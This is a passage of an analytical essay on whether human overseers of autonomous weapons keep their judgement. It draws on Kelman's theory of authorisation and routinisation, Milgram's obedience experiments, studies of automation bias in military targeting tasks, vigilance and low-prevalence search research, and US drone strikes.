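Kelman's theory resembles the philosopher Hannah Arendt's better-known account of Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the transport of Jews to the death camps. Arendt attended his trial in 1961 and concluded that his outstanding trait was thoughtlessness. She found that he spoke in stock phrases and seemed unable to see anything from another person's point of view, though he was not stupid. Kelman and Hamilton draw on Arendt for much of their material about the Nazis. But thoughtlessness is a failure in the person, who might carry it from one job to the next, whereas Kelman describes situations in which people who think well elsewhere do not think about the killing.

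One detail from My Lai favours Kelman's view, because it suggests that the soldiers' restraint came back as soon as the killing was over. At about eleven o'clock they stopped for lunch, and when two young girls came out of hiding, the men invited them to share the food. An hour earlier, some of the same men had been making sure that no child survived.

If restraint returns when the situation changes, the soldiers still had the ability to judge but had stopped using it while authority and routine made it seem unnecessary. This makes Kelman's theory harder to use as evidence that overseers lose a capacity. Kelman does describe some changes that build up over time, above all in how killers see their victims. But his theory explains the suspension of judgement better than its permanent decay, and a weapons overseer whose judgement is suspended might recover it after a change of shift or a pointed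 question.

The psychologist Albert Bandura called his theory *moral disengagement*. People normally keep to their own standards because breaking them brings guilt and self-contempt. Ways to avoid those feelings include giving the act a noble purpose, using a euphemism, passing responsibility to a superior, spreading it across a group, ignoring the harm and blaming the victim. Bandura also lists dehumanisation and cites Kelman. However, his theory covers all kinds of wrongdoing and describes how people change their own reasoning. One of his examples is Alvin York, an American soldier in the First World War who opposed killing on religious grounds. York's battalion commander quoted the Bible to him, and after a long night of prayer York became a dedicated fighter.

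York faced the moral question and found an answer he could accept, whereas nobody in Kelman's routinised office asks it. Two operators might approve the same bad target for these different reasons. An interviewer could perhaps tell them apart by asking why the strike was right, because the disengaged operator would have a justification ready, while the routinised one might be surprised by the question.

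### Killing for a cause and killing as punishment

Some psychologists think that Kelman makes killers too passive. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that people who commit atrocities under an authority usually identify with its cause and believe that they are doing something worthwhile. They put effort and initiative into it. In *The Cycle of Violence*, Littman and Paluck argue similarly that the violent group and the identity it gives its members are themselves motivating. Tyler sees something similar in the officers at My Lai, whom Kelman and Hamilton describe as eager and ambitious. Their vague instructions left plenty of room for the initiative that Calley showed.

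Kelman later moved some way towards this view. In *The policy context of torture* (Kelman, 2005), he writes that torturers typically see themselves as taking part in "a transcendent mission" to protect the state, which overrides whatever scruples they have. Authorisation then involves belief as well as obedience. The public may reason in a similar way. Many Americans appear willing to excuse even war crimes if the troops are fighting a just war, according to Good Authority's *Do Americans approve of Trump's pardons for court-martialed military officers?*

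Kelman's theory is that killers have lost sight of morality, but Alan Fiske and Tage Rai hold that much violence is morally motivated, because the attacker thinks that the victim deserves it or that honour or justice demands it. This directly challenges the role of dehumanisation, since punishment makes sense only if the victim is a person who can be guilty. In *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, Valdesolo, Graham and Rai report five experiments in which dehumanising the victims made people more willing to harm them for gain, but not as a moral response.

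Kelman was not writing about weapons overseers, but his theory can be applied to them. Suppose a targeting system proposes a strike on a house because a resident's phone has been in contact with a militia, and the video shows several small figures in the yard. On Kelman's account, the operator approves the strike without considering whether the figures are children, because the armed forces have adopted the system and approval has become routine by the fortieth house of the day. Kelman would expect such failures to increase with workload, whatever the operator thinks of the war, and to decrease when something makes the operator stop and look.

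In Haslam and Reicher's view, whether the operator approves the strike depends on what the operator thinks the unit stands for. An operator who is proud that their force spares civilians might stop the strike even after a long shift, while one whose unit takes pride in how many militants it kills might approve it and ask for more houses to strike. An operator who no longer believes in the war should refuse more often under the same orders.

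An operator who fits Fiske and Rai's theory may have seen the children clearly. If the militia killed members of the unit last week, the operator may think the strike is deserved and blame the militia for the children's deaths. The operator might even object strongly if the system recommended holding fire. In the previous section's terms, routinisation should reduce sensitivity, because the operator no longer looks closely enough to tell good proposals from bad. Moral anger should instead change the criterion, so that the operator demands overwhelming evidence before sparing this enemy.

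All three could be right about different people, or about one person on different days. Which safeguards would work depends on which one applies. A pause that forces the operator to look again would help with an operator acting out of routine but do little to stop one who wants the target dead.

### What the theory was built to explain

Kelman wanted to explain how people come to take part in the mass killing of civilians who pose no threat to them. He and Hamilton distinguished this from violence in self-defence or under strong provocation, which is at least morally debatable. Much of what an autonomous weapon might attack, such as a tank column or an incoming missile, therefore falls outside the original theory. The theory fits most closely when a campaign targets people whom a system has selected by category.

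The overseer's role also differs from the ones Kelman described. Calley's men shot people themselves, and Kelman's bureaucrats did paperwork that moved the killing forward. A handler who watches an autonomous weapon attack the wrong target has failed to stop the attack, which may feel less like killing and so meet less inhibition to begin with. Kelman's authorities are also people and institutions that can punish disobedience and take the blame. Güneysu, in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, applies the theory to soldiers who defer to a machine, and concedes that Kelman wrote about "slightly different hierarchical relations". The difference seems more than slight, since a machine cannot court-martial a soldier or stand trial.

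Kelman extended his theory from massacres to torture and, with Hamilton, to political scandals such as Watergate. *Crimes of Dispassion* (Renic and Schwarz, 2023) extends it again by placing autonomous weapons in a long history of systematic killing. But Kelman studied people who carry out or condone what others have ordered. He offered no evidence about people whose job is to watch a machine, so that evidence has to come from other sources.

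## Authorisation: obeying superiors and deferring to machines

Kelman's authorisation comes from people who can give orders, but Renic and Schwarz extend the term to machines. In their view, commanders and operators rarely understand how a targeting system reaches its results and so have little choice but to trust it. They concede that this is "not a formal, hierarchical process", and think the machine's authority comes from its apparent neutrality and superiority, which can sway people of any rank. Güneysu expects soldiers who have had a run of successful operations with a system to follow its solutions as if a seasoned veteran had ordered them.

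Whether this extension works depends on what "authority" means, because an overseer can defer for quite different reasons.

### Command, expertise and defaults

A lieutenant obeys a captain because captains have the right to give lieutenants orders. This is the authority of *command*, and it does not depend on the captain being correct. A patient who takes a doctor's advice accepts the authority of *expertise*, which lasts only as long as the patient believes the doctor knows better. A *default* is whatever happens unless someone acts to change it. It also has a kind of authority when changing it takes time, paperwork or an argument with a superior.

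Kelman used "authorisation" to mean command. Renic and Schwarz mostly describe expertise, and so does Güneysu, although the comparison with a veteran's orders mixes expertise with command. If half the entries on a machine's target list turned out to be wrong, an officer who used the list out of trust would stop using it. An officer whose colonel had ordered everyone to work from the list might carry on, and might not feel responsible for the results. If rejecting an entry required a form and two signatures, an officer might reject only the worst entries.

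Someone who obeys a command may think that the decision is not theirs to make, while someone who trusts an expert still thinks that the answer matters but believes the expert has already found it. That belief is often reasonable, as when a radar operator trusts a computer's estimate of a missile's speed. The risk is that people who trust a machine on what it measures well will also trust it on what it does not measure at all, such as whether a man with a rifle is only guarding his goats.

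A machine can also get its authority from human commanders. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, point out that an army's procedures might instruct soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The fault would then lie with the senior officers responsible for the procedures, not with the operator's psychology. Kelman's term "authorisation" applies to that case unchanged, because a human authority has approved the act in advance.

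### Milgram's experiments

The best-known evidence on obedience comes from experiments that the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran in 1961 and 1962, mostly at Yale University. Volunteers thought they were helping with a study of learning. Each played a "teacher" who was told to give a "learner" an electric shock for every wrong answer, raising the voltage each time, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. If the teacher hesitated, an experimenter told them to go on.

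In the baseline version, the teacher could hear the learner's cries from the next room, and 25 of 40 people (62.5%) continued to the end. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) notes that this was about 500 times the share psychiatrists predicted after reading the experiment's plan. The more familiar figure of 65% matches several similar versions, in which 26 of 40 continued to the end. Milgram ran 23 versions, and changes in the situation greatly affected how many people continued.

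| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else gives the shocks while the participant reads the questions | 37 of 40 |
| Baseline | 25 of 40 |
| Learner sits in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Participant holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves and can only be reached by phone | 9 of 40 |
| Two experimenters disagree about whether to continue | 4 of 20 |
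| Two other teachers refuse to continue | 4 of 40 |
| Participant chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 |

Haslam and colleagues pooled 21 versions of Milgram's experiment, with 740 participants, and found that 43.6% went to 450 volts. Eight features of the situation reliably affected obedience. It was higher when a legitimate experimenter stayed in the room and gave clear, consistent directions, and when the teacher's part in the shocks was indirect. It was lower when the learner was close by or was a friend or relative, and when other teachers refused.

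The highest figure in the table comes from the role most like an overseer's. The participant read out the questions while someone else pressed the switch, and 37 of 40 participants stayed to the end. They could have objected at any point, but not having to deliver the shocks themselves seems to have made it easier to continue.

In two less famous versions of the experiment, the experimenter left and another apparent volunteer proposed the shock levels. When the experimenter had put that person in charge, 11 of 20 participants continued to the highest shock. When the person only made suggestions, 4 of 20 did. With groups this small the difference could be partly chance, but it suggests that people defer more to a source with no authority of its own when a recognised authority has delegated to it. A targeting system that a general has formally adopted is more like the volunteer put in charge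 than the one who only made suggestions.

Milgram explained his results by an "agentic state", in which people come to see themselves as instruments of someone else's will. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* lists rival explanations: people dislike defying an authority openly, the unexpected role catches them off guard, and they tend to continue what they have started.

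Alexander Haslam (not the Haslam who pooled the data) and Stephen Reicher think that killers usually believe in their cause, and they apply this idea to Milgram's experiments. On their account, participants who continued identified with the science and wanted to help it, while those who stopped identified with the learner. *Shock Treatment* describes a first test, in which observers read about Milgram's versions of the experiment and estimated how far each would make people identify with either side. The estimates correlated strongly with actual obedience. But Milgram never measured identification, so the test relies on estimates made after the fact.

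*Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity* adds evidence from a prison study that the researchers ran with the BBC. Men randomly assigned to be guards or prisoners did not simply adopt their roles, and the prisoners' sense of being a group helped them challenge the guards. Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022), in *Engaged followership and toxic science*, tested the idea with an online version of Milgram's task. In two studies, people went further when they thought they were advancing neuroscience rather than social science, but a third study did not replicate the effect.

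This reinterpretation gives Renic and Schwarz's argument a little support. Milgram's experimenter had no power to punish anyone, and part of his authority came from being a scientist who seemed to know what he was doing. But his apparent expertise had little effect without instructions. When participants could choose the voltage themselves, with the same scientist in the room, only one of 40 went to the maximum.

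### The sense of agency under orders

*The obedient mind and the volitional brain* points out that Milgram's studies described when coercion works but not how it changes behaviour. Coercion may do this by weakening the *sense of agency*, the feeling of being the author of one's actions and their consequences. People tend to describe this feeling in ways that flatter them, so researchers often measure it indirectly, by asking people to judge the time between an action and its result. They judge this interval to be shorter when they act voluntarily than when they act involuntarily.

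*The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier experiment with civilians. One volunteer could press a key to give another a real, painful shock in return for extra money. In some trials the volunteers chose freely, and in others the experimenter told them what to do. Each key press set off a tone after a short delay, and the volunteers estimated the length of the delay. They judged it to be longer when they were following orders, which suggests that they had a weaker sense of having caused the outcome. Electrodes on the scalp also recorded a weaker brain response to the tone under orders.

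The researchers then ran the experiment with military participants in two studies. The first compared 39 civilian students with 38 junior officer cadets. The second compared 28 junior cadets, 30 senior cadets and 27 privates.

| Group | More sense of agency in free choices than under orders? | Stronger response to the tone in free choices? |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian students | Yes | Yes |
| Junior cadets | No | Yes |
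| Senior cadets | Yes | No (strong in both) |
| Privates | No | No (weaker than senior cadets in both) |

When they chose freely, the junior cadets had a lower sense of agency than the civilians, but under orders the two groups did not differ significantly. On this measure, the cadets felt as if they were following orders even when they were free to choose, so their "no" in the middle column should not be read as resistance to orders. Whether a ranked officer or a civilian ran the session made no difference.

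Caspar and colleagues suggest that senior cadets differ because officer training stresses personal responsibility. They also checked whether the difference arises because people with a stronger sense of agency stay in the army, but found that the junior cadets who later left had a stronger sense of agency than those who stayed.

These results bear on whether overseers lose a capacity or only stop using it. The soldiers at My Lai seemed to recover their restraint by lunchtime, which suggests they had only stopped using it. But if long service as a subordinate weakens the sense of authorship even in free choices, some of the effect outlasts the order. The evidence for this is limited, because the researchers compared different people at one moment and did not follow anyone through a career. Also, someone who overestimates a delay of less than a second is not necessarily less likely to refuse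 an order.

Giving orders, like obeying them, seems to weaken a person's sense of agency. In *Only giving orders?*, people who ordered someone else to deliver a shock had a weaker sense of agency than people who chose freely and delivered it themselves. A commander who authorises an autonomous weapon might feel that the handler launched it, while the handler might feel that the commander did.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

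Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. An *error of commission* is following wrong advice, as when an operator approves a strike on a bus because the screen labels it a troop carrier. An *error of omission* is failing to act because the machine gave no alert, as when a handler overlooks an ambulance in a convoy. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more of these errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied, so good machines may be harder to supervise than mediocre ones.

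*Algorithm aversion* means rejecting a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement, even when evidence suggests the machine is more reliable. It can be lethal. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

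### A robot's advice on whether to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) provides striking evidence of deference. Participants playing drone operators saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with one for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, after which they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had told them it was fallible. Participants did not learn during the task whether any answer was right.

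In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants changed their answer in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but accuracy after a disagreement was 53.8%. In a second, online experiment with 423 people, participants changed their answer in 67.3% of such cases, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. It made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen, and a humanlike manner mattered only slightly. Participants changed their answer 65.1% of the time even when the machine displayed its answers in a text box.

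Participants seem to have reversed their answers because they trusted the robot's expertise. Those who rated the robot as more intelligent did so more often, and participants in the second experiment thought on average that the robot was better at the task than they were. Holbrook and colleagues conclude that participants were not simply conforming or deferring to the robot as an authority, which counts against Güneysu's comparison with orders. However, participants rated the robot after the task, so some may have decided it was intelligent to justify their reversals.

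The experiment also made deference unusually attractive. Participants rated their confidence in their first answers at about 55 out of 100. Someone who is nearly guessing can reasonably change their answer when they have no evidence that their partner is incompetent. The experiment had no human adviser for comparison, so the results do not show that machines sway people more than other people do. Holbrook and colleagues also stress that the task does not resemble the way armed forces identify targets.

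### Aircraft identification in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, did include human advisers. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of the tail. Participants completed five practice rounds and then ten real ones, in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most rounds, after answering, they received a recommendation that was randomly right or wrong and could change their answer. The adviser was either an AI or a human analyst, and the researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing.

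Participants switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. They switched most often for well-trained human analysts, but when the adviser was still in testing, they switched more often for an AI than for a human. The effects were small. Describing the AI as well tested raised switching by less than two percentage points, and making the round harder raised it by about three and a half. Self-confidence seems to have mattered more. People who had got every practice round right switched on an AI's advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who had got none right.

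People with a little experience of AI were the most likely to follow its advice. Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and use of it into one index. The predicted chance of changing an answer on an AI's advice was 20% for people at the bottom of the index, 25% for people with a modest background and 16% for people at the top. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this evidence, giving military operators a brief introduction to AI might make them more trusting of it than giving them no training.

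Switching is only a rough measure of automation bias, because it includes people who switched to the right answer as well as those whom the advice misled. Participants also averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so taking advice made more sense for them than it would for a trained observer.

### Cadets and soldiers who distrust the machine

In 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were of similar age and had been to university. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. For trials with wrong advice alone, the estimates are 8.3% and 18.2%, from a statistical model that adjusts for differences such as practice scores. The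 cadets switched their answers 8.5% of the time for a well-tested adviser and 4.6% for one still in testing. Whether the adviser was human made little difference.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that aversion was far more common than bias. The 45% figure is doubtful. For the cadets, it comes from 516 trials in which the advice supposedly contradicted their first answer. But 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved an AI, so they would have had about 524 easier rounds with AI advice in total (236 × 5 × 4/9). The 516 trials therefore seem to include rounds in which the cadet was right from the start and the AI agreed, and keeping a correct answer is not aversion. This problem does not affect the finding that cadets followed wrong advice less often.

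*Black Box Warfare* (2026) provides better evidence of distrust. It reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a replica of a real targeting system. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants showed strong aversion to the algorithm, especially when a strike threatened high collateral damage. In an article for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the researchers explain that participants approved strikes more readily when relying on a human intelligence officer than when relying on the software, but that more detailed information closed this gap. They found no evidence of automation bias, but caution that this is a single study.

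This kind of aversion is not necessarily good oversight. Someone who rejects more of a machine's proposals, even at random, will catch more of the wrong ones but also reject more of the correct ones. The soldiers may also have trusted the human intelligence officers too much. Closing the gap by making people more willing to approve the software's strikes is an improvement only if those strikes are good.

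A machine's advice may hardly matter when people can see the situation for themselves. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts*, a paper from the Australian Army's research centre, reports experiments in which participants decided whether to shoot, with or without help from image-analysing AI. The AI had no significant effect on their decisions in straightforward situations where they were confident of their own senses.

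Machines can still influence moral choices. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), cadets playing drone operators weighed the presence of enemies against the risk of collateral damage. Support from an aggressive or a conservative AI influenced their decisions in morally difficult cases.

Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 41 American cadets work with a robot adviser for three months and another 21 work with a human one. The cadets then faced a hypothetical choice about how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in a war. The adviser recommended the option with the fewest deaths overall, which meant sacrificing all the civilians. About 49% of the cadets with a robot moved towards that option, as did 48% of those with a human. When the adviser recommended protecting civilians instead, 28 of the 30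 who had moved changed their answer again.

The robot influenced the cadets about as much as a person did, although it had no right to command anyone. Wolff similarly found that AI and human advice had comparable effects across nine moral dilemmas. But the influence on the cadets looks shallow, since the next piece of advice easily displaced it. Tossell and colleagues also had no comparison group that received no advice, so some cadets might have changed their answers simply because they were asked twice.

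### Why people trust too much or too little

These findings conflict less than they seem to. People rely on a machine when they doubt their own perception and have no reason to doubt the machine. Holbrook's participants saw each image for only about half a second, whereas participants in the Australian experiments could rely on their own eyes. The West Point cadets got 77% of their practice rounds right, against 52% for the comparison group, so they needed less help. Short deadlines increase reliance, and Horowitz and Kahn cite research suggesting that higher stakes reduce it. But stakes cannot be the whole explanation, because Holbrook's participants deferred even when reminded about dead children.

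Seeing a machine fail also makes people distrust it, even if it is normally reliable. An operator who approves strikes from another continent may rarely find out that a target was wrong, and so may never have the experience that would make them more careful. An operator who does learn of one terrible mistake may become too distrustful and reject good warnings for months.

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its characteristic errors after the researchers took it away, and the bias spread to ambiguous cases. This is closer to a loss of competence than anything in Milgram's experiments. An operator who has spent months with software that labels men with spades as bomb-layers might keep making the same mistake without it, although a short experiment can't show how long such a habit would last.

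Most of these experiments concern errors of commission by people who receive advice on each case. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not test errors of omission. The experiments therefore reveal little about a handler who approves no individual targets and whose typical mistake would be to miss something when no alert came.

### Responsibility and doubt

An order from a superior and a recommendation from a machine can lead an operator to approve the same bad strike for different reasons. An operator under orders can think that the decision belongs to someone else, and may fire even when quite sure that the targets are civilians, as Meadlo did in tears at My Lai. When the recommendation comes from a machine, the operator may feel fully responsible for the strike but approve it because they trust the system's identification of the targets as militants.

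Using Kelman's term "authorisation" for both obeying superiors and deferring to machines hides this difference, which affects what might lead an operator to use their own judgement again. Proof that the software often mistakes farmers for fighters should shake the confidence of an operator who trusted it, but it may not affect one who thinks that choosing targets is the colonel's responsibility.

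In practice, obeying and deferring can mix, since people can evidently use a machine as an excuse even though it cannot take the blame. The cadets in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either AI, although an indirect measure of their sense of agency rose in the morally difficult cases. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people who involved an AI in deciding how much money to give someone else gave less, and those who attributed more responsibility to the AI were more likely to involve it.

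People can also defer to a machine while still doubting its answer. When Holbrook's robot agreed with participants, their confidence rose by about 16 points. But in the first experiment, those who gave way when it disagreed rated their confidence at 49 out of 100 before they changed their answer and 48 afterwards. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers who doubt whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. Anyone who switched from "civilian" to "enemy" with that little confidence, and then fired, did so while still in doubt.

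## Routinisation: how repetition removes the moment of decision

An operator may have doubts and fire anyway. Kelman thought that routine could prevent such doubts from arising, by leaving people fewer decisions to make and by keeping their attention on the details of the job.

An individual can become absorbed in the details of a task. An operator reviewing a proposed strike might compare two sets of coordinates, check the date of the video and confirm the choice of bomb. These tasks have right answers, and a conscientious person could get them right two hundred times in a row without asking whether the man at the coordinates should die. Calley said My Lai was "no great deal", and in *The My Lai Massacre* Kelman and Hamilton suggest he probably meant it was all in a day's work.

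Dividing work within an organisation has a similar effect. Suppose one analyst confirms that a phone belongs to a militia member and another traces it to a house. A third estimates how many neighbours a bomb would kill, a lawyer compares that number with a limit, and an operator releases the bomb. All five may do their jobs well, yet none has decided that killing this man is worth the neighbours' lives. Kelman and Hamilton add that people in such a chain start to judge their work by other standards, such as their unit's productivity. Renic and Schwarz expect the same with autonomous weapons, where different people design the system, write its algorithms and set its parameters. They expect speed and correct procedure to become the measure of good work.

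Research on repetition covers four effects that are easy to confuse. Attention declines over a long watch, people miss things that rarely appear, and they dismiss warnings when most are false alarms. Killing may also make further killing easier.

### Attention over a long watch

During the Second World War, radar operators on British aircraft kept missing German submarines. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why. In his best-known test, volunteers watched a pointer move around a clock-like dial and reported when it occasionally made a double step. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews this work and the 75 years of research that followed. Volunteers detected clearly fewer double steps after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break, or telling people how well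 they were doing could reduce or remove this decline, but urging them to pay attention had no effect.

Psychologists still disagree about the cause, as Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) acknowledge in *Advances in vigilance research*. Some early experiments suggested that watchers become worse at telling signals from background, and others that they become more reluctant to report a signal. The two are hard to separate because most watchers give hardly any false alarms to begin with, so growing reluctance can only show up as missed signals, which failing perception would also cause. Watchers may also stop looking for a while because they are daydreaming or nearly asleep. Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single explanation will cover every case.

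Whatever the cause, the decline probably has little to do with conscience. Jumping spiders show a similar decline, and caffeine reduces it in them as it does in people. Watchers also recover quickly after a break, which suggests that their abilities are intact. This evidence applies most directly to a handler watching a quiet screen, who might miss an ambulance at the end of the first hour and spot the next one after a phone call.

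### Looking for something rare

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they can look for as long as they like. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search cluttered images, somewhat like the ones airport baggage screeners see. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that they missed 16% when a tenth of the images contained a target, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Extremely rare targets may be much harder to find. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a search game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

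Experts doing their real jobs seem to have the same difficulty. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the ordinary work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. Even with these added, only about 1% of all the mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of the 14 radiologists read all 100 cases in a single session, knowing that they were in a study, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six. The comparison isn't perfect, since the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the frequency of cancer. But if motivation made a difference, the radiologists would probably have tried harder with what they took to be real patients.

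Some of these misses may be slips of the hand. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the laboratory experiment with 20 people and gave half of them a key for correcting their previous answer. Participants without the key missed 10% of common targets and 31% of rare ones. Those with the key missed 4% of common targets and 10% of rare ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Many had apparently seen the target just as they pressed "absent". An operator who approves a strike too quickly can correct the mistake only if someone can still call off the strike.

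The best summary of the evidence is *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. Effects were larger in smaller studies, so the true shift may be smaller than the published average, but its direction was consistent.

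This suggests that an overseer who misses rare errors can recognise a bad proposal as well as before but has become more reluctant to reject one. That reluctance is often sensible. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks they have seen a flying saucer and is probably wrong. But the reluctance becomes dangerous when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm.

Feedback helped Mackworth's watchers, but Caruso and colleagues found that giving it after every answer made people more reluctant to report rare targets, probably because nearly all of it confirmed that nothing was there. An operator who hears "target confirmed" after each strike may similarly learn to expect no errors. Without feedback, people in some classification tasks start to apply a category more broadly as true examples become scarce. An operator who never learned the results of strikes might therefore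 begin to see errors where there were none, although experiments on visual search have not reliably produced this effect.

### The better the machine, the harder its errors are to catch

A person reviewing a machine's proposals is looking for a rare target, the machine's mistakes. As the machine improves, its mistakes become rarer, and the reviewer is likely to catch a smaller share of them. The miss rates in Wolfe's experiment can illustrate what might happen with 1,000 proposals, although the volunteers were not approving strikes.

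| Proposals that are wrong | Number wrong | Share the overseer misses | Wrong proposals approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 100 | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 10 | 30% | 3 |

With more accurate machines, the overseer catches a smaller share of the wrong proposals, 70% instead of 93%, but far fewer get through. A commander who wants to avoid mistaken strikes should therefore still prefer the most accurate machine, though its accuracy may dangerously encourage commanders to strike more often. If 1% of proposals are wrong and the overseer misses 30% of those, the overseer would approve 16 wrong proposals in about 5,300. With a machine that is wrong 10% of the time, the overseer would approve the same number in only 1,000.

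The figures also show how a test could overstate an overseer's ability to catch errors. If examiners make half the proposals in an exercise wrong, the overseer may catch 93% of the wrong ones, and commanders may then expect the same rate in a job where errors are much rarer. Designers will presumably fix the common errors first, so those left for the human to catch may be extremely rare, like the items that players of the search game usually missed.

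A heavy workload adds to the problem. An operator who must review 480 proposals in an eight-hour shift has one minute for each, without breaks. If 1% of the proposals are wrong, the operator will see about five mistakes per shift. If one proposal in ten looks odd and the operator spends five minutes examining each of these, those 48 proposals take 240 minutes, which leaves 33 seconds for each of the other 432. The operator can pursue a doubt about one target only by looking less carefully at others, and the five mistakes may be among the proposals that looked normal.

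Some reviews of targets in Gaza reportedly took less than a minute. A minute can be enough for a careful look. Fleck and Mitroff note that radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, but radiologists usually read fewer than 100 images a day and don't have to decide whether a death is justified.

### Warnings that are usually false

Engineers might add a warning that appears when civilians may be near a target. If it appears on half of all proposals and is usually wrong, operators may learn to click past it. Unlike a tired watcher, who might miss the warning, they still see it but no longer treat it as a reason to stop.

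*Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes this problem among network-security analysts, who search for attacks among alerts that are mostly false. The best-known figures come from medicine, where software warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of these warnings in 2006 and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of them. Many of the overrides were probably correct, for example when a patient had already taken two drugs together for years without harm. A high override rate may mean that the software is poor, that doctors have stopped reading the warnings, or both.

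Habituation may not be the main reason people stop responding to warnings. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that clinicians became less likely to accept reminders as they received more of them for the same patient, especially when the reminders repeated earlier ones. But they found no sign that clinicians gradually stopped responding to a newly introduced alert. If the same is true of weapons operators, showing them fewer and more accurate warnings would help more than replacing experienced operators with new ones.

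### Does killing make further killing easier?

In *Killing Begets Killing* (2007), Andy Martens and colleagues tested whether killing leads people to kill more. Volunteers dropped bugs into a machine that appeared to grind them up, though the bugs survived. The researchers told some volunteers to kill more bugs than others in a "practice" task, then gave everyone a fixed time to kill as many as they liked. In two of the three studies, people who had killed more in the practice task went on to kill more in the timed task, provided they felt some similarity between themselves and bugs. In the third, people who had killed more in the practice task felt better the more they killed in the timed one.

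The effect appeared in people who had a reason to feel uneasy, and the researchers suggest that these people killed more partly to justify what they had already done. One would not expect this if repetition simply made people numb, and it fits Bandura's moral disengagement better than Kelman's routinisation.

A 2010 follow-up compared the apparent killing with a simulated version and found that practice alone did not explain the increase. The follow-up shares authors with the original study, so it is not an independent replication. Even if the effect is real, it lasted for minutes in a laboratory and involved bugs. Whether it applies to someone who approves strikes on people for months is largely a guess.

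### The American drone programme

The American drone campaigns of the war on terror are the closest thing to a historical test of routine in remote killing. In a personality strike, crews attacked someone whose identity the United States believed it knew. In a *signature strike*, as Güneysu explains, they attacked people whose names they might not know because their behaviour matched a pattern associated with terrorism. Analysts built these patterns from intercepted communications, financial records and long observation of people's daily lives. The reasoning was that someone who behaves as terrorists have behaved is probably a terrorist. This could fail in a region where many men carry guns, because a convoy of armed men might be travelling to a wedding.

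Renic and Schwarz argue that targeting standards deteriorated as killing became routine. They contrast the official justification, that the strikes were aimed at confirmed terrorists "at the highest level", with the journalist Ryan Devereaux's description of "a never-ending stream of nobodies". Devereaux was reporting on leaked documents about a campaign in north-eastern Afghanistan, where airstrikes killed more than 200 people between January 2012 and February 2013. Of these, 35 were the intended targets. The others were not necessarily civilians, but the military counted them as enemies by default, much as it had the dead in Vietnam.

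These sources show a gap between what officials said and whom the strikes killed, but they are weaker evidence that standards declined over time. Secretary of State John Kerry used the phrase "at the highest level" in May 2013, after the Afghan campaign in the leaked documents had ended, so his statement does not establish what standard crews applied at the start.

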